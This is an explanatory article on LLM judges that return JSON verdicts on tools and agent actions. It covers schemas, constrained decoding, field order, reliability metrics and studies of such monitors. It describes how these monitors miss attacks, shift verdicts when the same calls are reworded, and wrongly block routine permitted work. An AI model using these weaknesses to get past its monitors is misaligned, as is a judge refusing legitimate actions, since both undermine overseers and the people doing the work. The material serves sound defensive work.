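# JSON-only language model judges for security policy questions, and whether the constraints make their verdicts reliable

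## How a JSON-only security judge works

A JSON-only security judge is a large language model that answers fixed questions about the safety of software and replies only with a JSON object. JSON is a text format of named fields and values that programs can read. Engineers restrict the judge to this format because another program, not a person, reads the reply and acts on it. The judge may assess a tool, a piece of code, or a single action that an AI agent is about to take. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a file reader or a web client.

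Researchers and engineers disagree about how this arrangement affects the quality of the verdicts. Some argue that fixed questions and fixed answers make verdicts dependable, others that requiring JSON weakens a model's reasoning, and others that the format itself does little harm. Most controlled experiments on format use mathematics and logic problems, so their results may not apply to a security judge.

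### One tool, three questions

In an invented example, a developer asks a company to approve log-summary, a tool that the company's coding agent would use on server logs. According to its description, the tool reads a log file and returns a short summary. The source code does this, but it also sends the last 200 lines of the log to an outside server as a crash report whenever the tool cannot parse a line.

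A judge can decide whether to approve a tool before its first use or whether to allow a particular call during a task. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), a framework for controlling agents' tools, separates the initial vetting from the later decision, which it calls runtime authorization. Runtime authorization depends on context, since a network connection can be harmless in a weather query but dangerous just after the agent has read sensitive files.

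The prompt to the judge begins with evidence, and the choice of evidence limits what any judge can find. Ravindran and Deochake arrange evidence in four levels, each taking more resources to produce than the last: the supplier's description of the tool, which may be incomplete; a trace of the tool's requests to the operating system; a mock run that shows the tool's effects; and analysis of the source code, which can expose behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. A mock run of log-summary on a clean log would not trigger the crash report. A trace might record a network connection without showing what data passed over it. The company therefore supplies the description, a trace and the source code.

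Three policy questions follow, each a fixed question that applies one written rule to the case:

1. Does the tool send the contents of files to a host outside the company's network?
2. Does the tool download code and run it?
3. Does the tool read passwords, keys or access tokens that its stated purpose does not require?

The permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "insufficient evidence". The prompt ends with an instruction to reply only in JSON that fits a schema, a description of the fields the answer must have and the values each may take. Constrained prompting is the combination of the two: asking only fixed policy questions, and prescribing the form of the answer in the prompt. The schema for log-summary looks like this:

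```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sends_files_out": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["yes", "no", "insufficient_evidence"]
    },
    "runs_downloaded_code": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["yes", "no", "insufficient_evidence"]
    },
    "reads_credentials": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["yes", "no", "insufficient_evidence"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["sends_files_out", "runs_downloaded_code", "reads_credentials"],
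  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` lists hold the permitted values, `required` makes all three fields compulsory, and the last line rules out any further fields. The model replies:

```json
{
  "sends_files_out": "yes",
  "runs_downloaded_code": "no",
  "reads_credentials": "no"
}
```

Ordinary code then applies these rules, in order:

| Reply | Decision |
|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or malformed, or containing a value outside the list | Human review |
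| At least one "yes" | Deny |
| No "yes", at least one "insufficient_evidence" | Human review |
| "no" three times | Allow |

The code denies log-summary because of the first answer. The schema and these rules together make up the output contract, which differs across real systems. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses four verdicts for agents' actions (allow, warn, block and review) and requires "review" whenever the judge is unreachable or its response is malformed. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) has the model return a two-way label with a short justification, which code maps to allow, block or alert. One judge prompt in *VEPA* (2026), a work on guardrails for agents, offers only "allow" and "refuse" and tells the model to refuse anything too ambiguous to justify allowing. The log-summary contract would instead send an ambiguous case to a person.

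### Four ways of obtaining the JSON

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the system draws the next token from them. Nothing in this procedure restricts the output to JSON. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) notes that an unconstrained model can produce a curly brace at any point, even where it breaks the format.

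The simplest way to get JSON-only output is to ask for it in the prompt. This often works, but nothing enforces the instruction. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, and training alone brought it to 93% on the company's schema-following benchmark, compared with under 40% for the older GPT-4. Those scores measure only whether the output matched the schema, and the benchmark used general schemas rather than security questions.

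JSON mode, a setting in some model interfaces, ensures that a reply parses as JSON, apart from some edge cases. It does not ensure that the reply has the right fields, according to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, so `{"verdict": "probably fine"}` would pass. The developer must still ask for JSON in the prompt. Otherwise the model may produce whitespace, which is legal in JSON, until it reaches the length limit.

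Constrained decoding enforces the schema itself. Before each draw, the system works out which tokens could legally come next and blocks all the others. Once the log-summary reply has reached `"sends_files_out": "`, the only legal tokens are those that begin one of the three permitted answers. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, $x_{<t}$ the text so far, $\ell_t(v)$ the logit of token $v$ at step $t$, and $A_t$ the set of legal tokens. The mask, in the form that *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives it, and the resulting probabilities $q$ are

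$$m_t(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \in A_t \\ -\infty & \text{if } v \notin A_t \end{cases}$$

$$q(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp\big(\ell_t(v) + m_t(v)\big)}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp\big(\ell_t(w) + m_t(w)\big)}$$

A blocked token has no chance of appearing, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The probabilities of the legal tokens rise to sum to one, and their ratios stay the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that some systems save time by computing the legal tokens for every state once per schema and then looking them up.

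The mask looks only one token ahead, and this can shift the balance between answers. Suppose that the model, at the first answer in the log-summary reply, has the following invented probabilities:

| Next token | Without a mask | With the mask | Model's own odds among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| in | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| possibly | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

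The mask allows "in" because it can begin "insufficient_evidence". Without the mask, the model would have continued that way only a quarter of the time, and otherwise with something like "in some cases". Once the model has produced "in", the mask allows only "insufficient_evidence", so that answer appears three times as often as it would under the model's own odds. *Attention Meets Reachability* shows that masked sampling does not in general match the model's distribution over valid outputs. Matching it would require weighting each token by the probability that a valid reply follows, and Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) note in *The Format Tax* that sampling exactly in this way is intractable. Part of the dispute over the format tax is how much this distortion reduces accuracy. The format tax is accuracy with freeform answers (ordinary prose with no required format) minus accuracy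 when a format is required.

A developer can also get JSON by forcing a function call. Model interfaces let a developer describe functions, and a model calls one by producing a JSON object of arguments for it. For log-summary, the developer would define a function `record_verdict` with the three answers as its arguments and set the interface to require a call to it. The function need not do anything, since the program only reads the arguments. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the interface for Claude models writes the opening of the reply in advance, so no explanation can precede the call even if the developer asks for one in the prompt. The same page states that a forced call cannot be combined with thinking, which is reasoning text that a model generates before its visible answer and outside the required format. A separate "strict" setting is needed to guarantee that the arguments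 fit the schema.

Support for forced calls has narrowed. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a notebook since revised for newer models, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts them, while Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 return an error. The alternatives for those three models are schema-constrained output, strict function definitions, or a plain instruction to call the function by name. In the notebook's tweet-sentiment examples, Haiku 5.5 generated 159 thinking tokens for one tweet when free to choose whether to call a function, and none when forced. For another tweet, the forced model made the required call and an unrequested call to a calculator, so decision code should not assume that exactly one call will arrive.

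### What a valid reply leaves open

If the model had overlooked the crash-report function, it would have answered "no" three times in equally valid JSON, and the code would have allowed the tool. A mask cannot prevent this error. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), masking guarantees only what the decoder can emit, not that generation will end or that the output will have the right meaning. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested schema enforcement on agents that process orders, not on security judges. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 31.3% on semantic correctness with a prompt alone and 30.7% with an enforced schema, while a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 83.0% and 81.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Enforcement did help a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reducing its rate of unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%. The paper advises against ever letting schema-valid output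 execute a transaction without a further check on its content.

The guarantee that the output will match the required format also has exceptions. A model may refuse a request on safety grounds instead of returning JSON. A security judge routinely reads attack code, so its designers should expect some refusals. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide to constrained decoding, warns that a refusal still arrives with a success code, so the program must check the stated reason for stopping. A reply that reaches the length limit may also break off mid-field.

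A complete reply can still differ from the schema in capitalisation. The difference usually occurs in a word after a space, so one-word answers such as "yes" are less at risk, but the consequences depend on the decision code. A rule that denies on "yes" and allows everything else would let a tool through on "Yes". The log-summary contract allows only if three answers exactly match "no", and an oddly capitalised answer goes to a person.

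### What the constraints remove

A human reviewer who read the log-summary source might write half a page, noting that the crash report is probably an oversight rather than an attack and that deleting one function would fix it. The schema doesn't allow that discussion. It also doesn't allow an answer such as "only when parsing fails", which is more accurate than "yes" and would matter to anyone deciding whether to ask the developer for a change.

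The model also has no way to flag a problem with the question. If the crash-report server belonged to the company but stood in a commercial data centre, whether it was a host "outside the company's network" would depend on what the rule's author meant. The closest of the three answers would be "insufficient evidence", which is inaccurate because the evidence is complete and the rule is unclear. OpenAI warns of a related problem, that a model will always try to fit the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. A designer can partly address this by adding a fourth answer, such as "question does not apply", but the decision code then needs another branch.

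Some implementations also prevent the judge from gathering more evidence. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that an active JSON grammar can block the tags that open a tool call, because they do not fit the grammar. A judge that needed to read a second source file could not request it. Other systems avoid this problem. Anthropic, for example, applies its grammars to the model's direct output and leaves tool calls and thinking unconstrained.

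The log-summary schema has no field for written reasoning, so unless the model has thinking switched on, its first meaningful token is a verdict.

### Why the order of fields matters

A designer who wants reasons as well as verdicts can add a text field, and must then decide where to put it. Because each token depends on the tokens before it and on none that come after, the two possible orders are different procedures. For an input $x$, a verdict $y$ and a rationale $r$, they are

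$$\text{verdict first:}\quad p(y \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y)$$

$$\text{rationale first:}\quad p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

If the verdict comes first, the rationale cannot influence it. When the rationale comes first, the model can write "the function on line 88 posts log lines to an outside address" and then choose its verdict with that sentence in view. A model with thinking switched on has already generated reasoning before either field. The *VEPA* prompt puts the decision before the rationale, while a sample schema that OpenAI published in 2024 for comparing two numbers puts the reasoning steps before the answer. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) treats the answer-first order as an adversarial condition in its tests on numerical problems, but it studies diffusion language models, which need not generate text from left to right, so the order on the page may matter less for them.

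The fields in a reply don't always follow the schema's order. OpenAI's interface keeps that order, but Anthropic's puts all required fields before optional ones. An optional `evidence` field at the top of the schema would therefore come after the three required verdicts, even if the designer wanted the evidence first. Marking every field as required prevents this. Anthropic also says that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

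### Four meanings of "reliable"

Calling a JSON-only judge reliable can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim about a judge's reply is that its form is valid, so a program can read it. Constrained decoding ensures this unless the model refuses, the reply is cut off, or it contains stray capitals. A stronger claim is that the verdict matches the facts. For example, log-summary sends log lines to an outside host, so a correct judge answers "yes". Testing correctness requires cases for which someone has independently established the right answer.

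Repeatability is agreement between runs on identical input. A judge that samples its tokens from the masked probabilities in the table above would give the same first answer on two runs only about 39% of the time. A judge that always picks the most likely token would answer "yes" on every run, as long as the scores did not vary. If the most likely token had been "no", that judge would have repeated the wrong answer just as consistently.

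A reliable verdict should also stay the same under changes that should not matter, such as a renamed variable, a reworded question or a different order of evidence. *ToolRosetta* (2026) tested this on security judgements by rewriting the same tool calls in other forms. The verdicts of TS-Guard, a judge trained on calls in JSON, shifted when the calls appeared as Python, shell commands or prose. On AgentDojo, a set of tests built around attacks on agents, shell commands changed the verdicts most. A judge can give the same verdict every time it sees one version of an input and still give a different verdict on another version.

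### Counting errors and missing answers

The usual measures of correctness are easy to misread when some replies are missing. Suppose the company runs its judge on 200 tools whose status it already knows. Its policy forbids 50 and permits 150. In these invented counts, "no usable answer" covers every case that ended in human review, whether the reply was malformed or the evidence was insufficient.

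| | Judge denied | Judge allowed | No usable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids | 36 | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| Policy permits | 12 | 123 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 48 | 132 | 20 | 200 |

The 9 forbidden tools that got through are false allows, and the 12 permitted tools that the judge blocked are false denies. Precision is the share of denials that were right: 36 of 48, or 0.75. Recall is the share of forbidden tools that the judge denied. Among the 45 forbidden tools with a usable answer it is 36/45, or 0.80. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a single figure that stays low if either one is low:

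$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.80}{0.75 + 0.80} \approx 0.77$$

Counting the 5 unanswered forbidden tools as misses lowers recall to 36/50, or 0.72, and F1 to about 0.73. It is not always clear whether published scores count unanswered cases as misses or exclude them, and excluding them makes a judge look better if it fails to answer the hard cases.

Coverage and yield account for missing answers. Coverage is the share of all cases with a usable answer, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Yield is the share of all cases with a correct answer, here 36 plus 123 out of 200, or 79.5%. It equals coverage multiplied by accuracy on the answered cases, which is 88.3% here. Yield counts every missing answer as a failure, including the 5 forbidden tools that went to a person and did no harm. It can also make a bad judge look good when most cases are harmless. A program that allowed every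 tool without reading it would have a recall of zero, but its yield on this set would be 75%, only 4.5 points below the judge's.

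## The case for fixed questions and fixed answers

A company can count its judge's false allows and false denies only if every verdict is one of a few known values. If the judge had written a page of prose about each of the 200 tools, someone would have had to decide which pages amounted to approval, and two readers might have disagreed. Software can act on a fixed answer without interpretation and log it with the version of the rule behind it. If a rule later turns out to be wrong, the company can use the log to find the decisions that depended on it.

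The other half of the security engineer's argument is that the question should be fixed. "Is this tool safe?" leaves the model to choose which harms count and how much usefulness can excuse them. "Does the tool send the contents of files to a host outside the company's network?" settles both in advance, and a person can check the answer against the source code. In *Prosa*, which is about grading chatbots' answers in Portuguese, Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) similarly argue that a verdict on a single criterion is easier to obtain than an overall score, which requires the judge to combine many considerations into one number. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge sees one pass-or-fail criterion at a time and none of the other 14, so it cannot excuse a failure on one because of a success on another. That matters in security too, since a tool's usefulness does not change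 whether it leaks log files.

Fixed criteria can also make judges more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, first had models score answers on a few abstract dimensions, then gave them a checklist frozen before grading. With the checklist, the rank correlation between model judges, which is 1 when two judges put the answers in the same order, rose from 0.35 to 0.82. But models that agree can share the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters on all seven test sets with graded criteria.

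### One policy applied in three ways

ToolGuardian is the most direct test of the argument on security decisions. Ravindran and Deochake implemented one policy as a logic program, as hand-written Python code with risk scores and thresholds, and as a prompt to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All three received the same structured facts and had to return a decision, tags explaining it and any restrictions in the same format. The model never read raw source code, because earlier stages had turned the evidence into statements such as `capability(T, network_access)`.

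The vetting test used 16 tools, eight of them benign and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions and did their advertised jobs, but one document converter, for example, also sent the documents to an outside server. A judge could admit a tool, admit it with a warning, admit it with restrictions, or reject it. Only rejection counted as a denial. The table gives F1 for denials, with accuracy in brackets.

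| Evidence available | Logic program | Hand-written code | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.56 (50%) | 0.56 (50%) | undefined (50%) |
| Plus system-call trace | 0.77 (81%) | 0.77 (81%) | 0.40 (63%) |
| Plus observed effects | 0.86 (88%) | 0.86 (88%) | 0.86 (88%) |
| Plus source analysis | 0.82 (81%) | 0.76 (69%) | 0.82 (81%) |

Given only descriptions, the model never rejected a tool, though it warned about five malicious ones. The other two versions rejected five malicious tools, but their scores imply that they also rejected five benign ones, which is no better than chance. When the evidence included observed effects, all three versions rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the benign ones.

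With source analysis, the model and the logic program each caught a seventh malicious tool but rejected two benign ones. The hand-written code caught all eight malicious tools but rejected five benign ones. One of the wrongly rejected tools was a terminal controller whose source showed that it could execute code and capture the screen, which is alarming but may be legitimate for that kind of tool. With so few tools, a single decision changes accuracy by more than six percentage points.

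The runtime test had 20 scenarios: 12 involved a single call and eight involved a sequence of calls. In one sequence, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits each step, but together they could send private records to an outside service, so the policy forbids the sequence. All three versions classified all 20 scenarios correctly.

Ravindran and Deochake then removed the explicit rules, the table of risky combinations and the closed list of reason codes from the model's prompt, but kept the facts the same. Accuracy fell to 75%, with four false denies and one false allow, and F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.84. These figures imply that the set held 14 forbidden scenarios and six permitted ones, so the model wrongly blocked four of the six permitted scenarios. A program that denied everything would have had an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 0.82.

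This is good evidence for writing the policy down, but almost no evidence about JSON. Losing the guidance about what to forbid hurt the model, which had to return an allow-or-block decision in both conditions. The logic program and the hand-written code also scored 20 out of 20 without any language model. A test of the format would need a condition in which the model applied the full policy and answered in prose, and the experiment had none. The reason codes, which are a fixed set of answers, were removed along with the rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fall was due to each.

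The perfect score is also limited evidence. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and present the result as a check that the implementations match the specification, not as a measure of performance in deployment. Even if the 14 forbidden scenarios had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score on them would be consistent with a false-allow rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence.

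### Hand-written rules with a model as second opinion

AgentTrust gives the model a smaller role. It first checks each action against 170 hand-written rules, then uses a model judge to help with ambiguous cases. The judge's prompt requires a risk level on five dimensions: data exposure, system impact, credential risk, scope creep (doing more than the task requires) and reversibility.

The JSON template that Yang prints puts the overall risk level and the verdict first, then a short explanation, then the five dimensions, which appear to divide the broad question into narrow ones. Because the model writes its verdict before the five narrow answers, they cannot influence it unless the model has thinking switched on. The answers may still be useful in a log.

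Yang tested the system on 300 scenarios written during its development and on a second set of 630. The headline accuracies, 95.0% and 96.7%, both come from rules alone, with the model judge switched off. A separate comparison used DeepSeek-V3 as the model and gave the rules a slightly lower score on the second set:

| | Accuracy | Safe actions flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios: rules only | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
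| 300 scenarios: rules and model | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| 300 scenarios: model only | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 630 scenarios: rules only | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 630 scenarios: rules and model | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| 630 scenarios: model only | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |

"Flagged" covers every verdict other than "allow", so it includes warnings that would not have stopped the action. "Missed" covers actions labeled for blocking that received "allow" or "warn".

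In the combined system, the model reviewed every action that the rules had not already blocked, and the system applied the more severe verdict. A judge added this way cannot increase missed attacks or reduce false alarms, so the useful result is how much each changes. On the first set, the model cut missed attacks by a factor of about seven and roughly quadrupled false alarms, a trade-off that might suit a production database better than a developer's laptop.

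Many of the false alarms concerned routine work, such as copying files to a staging server. Yang attributes them to missing context, because the prompt did not tell the model which servers or project policies applied. That fits the ToolGuardian result, where the model also blocked permitted actions when it lacked explicit rules. The comparison favours the hand-written rules, because Yang wrote them, labelled the 300 scenarios and added more rules after seeing failures on the other 630. None of the comparisons is between the five-dimension prompt and a plainer one.

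### Turning documents into policy questions

A judge can't apply a policy until someone writes it, and Kholkar and Ahuja tried to automate much of this work. In their system, a model reads an application's design documents, extracts the sentences that state security rules, and sorts them by whether they describe acceptable or unacceptable inputs or outputs. A second model checks each extracted rule. The system then attaches examples from the documents and turns the result into a prompt, which a security engineer reviews. The finished judge uses two labels, in-domain and out-of-domain.

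The judge was tested on two internal company applications, one for human resources and one for a security operations centre, with 100 labelled inputs and 100 labelled outputs for each. GPT-4o scored between 68% and 73%, and Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, scored between 59% and 66%. Gemma-1B scored between 32% and 42%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing at random between two labels. All three models had the same closed answers available, but this did not make Gemma-1B reliable.

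Results were worse for the extraction step. Security engineers had written reference policies for both applications, and OpenAI's o1, the best of four models at this step, found 53% of the rules for the first application and 19% for the second. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found 4% and 3%. An omission here is more serious than an error in the judge, because a judge limited to a fixed questionnaire never checks a rule that is missing from it, while one given a broad question might notice an unlisted danger. Kholkar and Ahuja rely on human review to catch gaps and describe the judge as a first line of defence.

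Other developers can write their own policy and give it to a model trained to apply one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such open-weight models, which take the developer's policy as input when they classify content. Developers can therefore change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

A narrow question takes a lot of work to write. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says a policy prompt should contain an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and does not break the rule, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing favoured policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the models can handle about 10,000. The answer can be a single digit,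 a JSON object that names the broken rule, or a longer object with a short rationale.

The published scores are for content moderation, not for judgements about tools or code. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under several policies at once. The general-purpose model it was trained from scored 32.5%, and the much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

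These numbers look low because a text counted as correct only if every label was right. If a judge answered each of five independent questions correctly 86% of the time, it would get all five right in about 47% of cases. The report doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single question from the 46.3% figure. On two other moderation sets, the larger safeguard model reached F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.79, about 2.5 points above the general-purpose model on each.

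OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. A company with that many labelled tools might not need a language model as its judge, but few companies are likely to have them.

### Filling in a form instead of writing a query

Another version of the argument for closed answers is that the model should only fill in a form, and ordinary code should do everything that requires precision. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested this on Joern, a tool that turns a program into a graph. Engineers search the graph with a specialised query language, for instance to find a path from user input to a database call. In one design, the model wrote the query itself. In another, it filled in a JSON object with the type of search, the start and end points and the desired output, and ordinary code built the query.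 In a third, the model worked as an agent and called search tools in several steps.

Narasimhan ran 20 search tasks three times on each model and counted the searches that returned the right result:

| Model | Writes the query | Fills in JSON | Works as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | excluded after technical failures |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
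| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The two small models often failed to produce JSON that matched the schema. Their coverage was 65% and 53%, and their accuracy on the completed attempts works out at 54% and 66%, so yield was only 35% for each, slightly above what they achieved by writing queries. The completed attempts may have been the easier ones. As a next step, Narasimhan suggests constrained decoding, which would raise coverage.

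The large models gain substantially, but JSON may not be the cause, because the task changed along with the format. The models had to answer in JSON, but they also no longer had to write in an obscure query language. Narasimhan suggests that the form turned code generation into something closer to classification, but says that the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation.

The breakdown for Qwen 72B supports the same conclusion. The form produced nine more correct results than direct queries did. Eight of the nine came from data-flow tasks, for which the schema had fields for the start and end of the flow. On tasks that combined several kinds of search, the two designs tied at 44%. The form seems to have helped where its author had already built the problem's structure into it. A security schema could do the same, but this experiment measured searches rather than security verdicts, even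 though 11 of the 20 tasks used a deliberately vulnerable web application.

### Separating the question from the format

None of these studies varies the narrowness of the question while holding the format fixed, and none does the reverse.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ravindran and Deochake | Rules, table of risky combinations, reason codes | Facts and allow-or-block decision |
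| Yang | Whether rules, a model or both decided | Scenarios and their labels |
| Kholkar and Ahuja | The model | Type of policy prompt and two-way label |
| OpenAI | The model | Policies and test texts |
| Narasimhan | The model's task and its output format | Search requests and target programs |

Outside security, Zhang (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asking models whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. The model, the inputs and the JSON verdict field stayed the same, while the instructions and the accompanying fields changed. One version used a broad rubric. Another had the judge split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. A third had it split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covered each one.

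On ASQA, a question set in which half of the test answers left out part of the reference, the accuracies were:

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer made the judges worse because a list of what an answer contains doesn't show what the answer omits. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers contradicted the reference outright, splitting the answer matched the broad rubric or beat it by up to about three points.

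A security judge could make the same mistake. If it checked each statement in the description of log-summary, it would find that the tool reads a log file and returns a summary, but it would miss the crash report. The questions have to start from the company's rules or the source code. This conclusion is an inference from a different task, and Zhang's labels were artificial because the incomplete ASQA answers were the first half of the full ones. On 60 rows that Zhang labelled by hand, with a looser standard of completeness, splitting the answer did better than the broad rubric for every judge.

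Zhang's prompts also listed the verdict as the first JSON field, before any claims. If the models kept to that order and did no reasoning beforehand, the written claims cannot have caused the differences, so the instruction alone must have changed what the models checked for.

Other comparisons find little gain in accuracy from splitting a question into parts. *SESSE* (2026) splits the question of which of two answers is better into sub-questions that the judge can answer only with A, B or not applicable. With capable judges, accuracy did not differ significantly from asking one broad question and letting the model reason first. The full version needed about 282 calls per example instead of one, though capable judges did equally well with a fifth as many sub-questions. The separate votes made it easier to see why a judge had gone wrong. The method lost the most accuracy on reasoning and code,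 because small closed questions could not establish whether a program would compile or a derivation was correct. Security judges often face similar questions, such as whether a chain of function calls ever reaches the network.

### How many questions to ask at once

A designer who has settled on several narrow questions can ask them all in one call, as in the log-summary prompt, or make a separate call for each. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library for judging with yes-or-no questions, supports both. Separate calls prevent the answer to one question from influencing the next, but they cost more.

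There is little evidence on accuracy. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss-safeguard warns that additional policies in one prompt cause "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy", but gives no figures. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three model judges both ways on 5,003 pairs of texts and criteria, none of them about security, and the choice changed none of their main conclusions. Those conclusions compare the judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers, so they are only indirect evidence about this choice.

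Separate calls are particularly risky in security because some dangers arise only from a combination of steps. The database read and the GitHub update in ToolGuardian would each pass a question about that step alone. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the checks on combinations from their hand-written code, it still classified all 12 single calls correctly but allowed four forbidden sequences. A questionnaire can catch such cases only if it asks about the sequence and the judge's input includes all the steps.

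The rule for combining the answers also matters. *AutoChecklist* can report the share of questions that an answer passes, which is reasonable for grading an essay. By that measure, log-summary would score two out of three. Under security contracts, a single "yes" is usually enough to deny a tool, so false denies become more common as the list of questions grows. If a judge wrongly answers "yes" to 3% of questions about harmless tools, and these errors are independent, it would deny about 9% of harmless tools with three questions and about 46% with 20.

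## The case that requiring JSON weakens reasoning

A model that must reply in JSON has to solve a problem and format its answer in the same text. Several groups of researchers have found that accuracy falls under this requirement, sometimes by a few points and sometimes by more than 20, but they disagree about why. If enforcing the format causes the drop, the designer of a security judge can ask for JSON without enforcing it, but if the request itself is the cause, the designer has to separate the reasoning from the JSON.

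The experiments used mathematics, logic, science, reading and classification questions, but no security judgements. The classification and multiple-choice tasks are the most similar to a policy question, because both require the model to pick from a fixed list of answers.

### Early evidence and a rebuttal

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models seven tasks. Three needed several steps of reasoning: solving school-level math word problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of the words in a list, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The other four were classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient or judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

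They compared prose answers with three degrees of restriction. The loosest was two-pass generation, in which the model answers freely and then converts its answer in a second call. In a stricter condition, the prompt described the format and its fields. The strictest used JSON mode. Two-pass generation scored about as well as prose for most models. The table gives percent accuracy for the other conditions on four of the tasks, averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

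| Task | Model | Prose | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
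| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| Sport | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Sport | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Sport | Llama 3 8B | 69.5 | 73.4 | 72.1 |

The near-zero scores in JSON mode came from the order of the fields. Tam and colleagues inspected GPT-3.5's replies to the last-letters task and found that every one put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before doing any reasoning. This is the field-order problem described earlier, and a schema that puts the reasoning first avoids it. With an interface that enforced a schema, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in prose, and 86.1% on last letters, compared with 83.1% in prose.

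Much of another large loss came from malformed replies rather than weaker reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified JSON fields, but about 60% of its JSON replies failed to parse. Malformed replies do not explain Llama's 42-point drop in accuracy on last letters, where almost every reply parsed.

On the classification tasks, JSON mode scored higher than prose in nine of the 12 comparisons for the three models in the table. Tam and colleagues suggest that a restricted set of answers prevents some mistakes, and that the chosen answer is harder to extract from prose, which would mean that part of the gain comes from scoring. The sport task is the most like a policy question because it asks for a two-way judgement. JSON mode changed accuracy on that task by between −2 and +10 points. The largest gain is doubtful because GPT-3.5's prose score had a standard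 deviation of 27 points across versions of the prompt.

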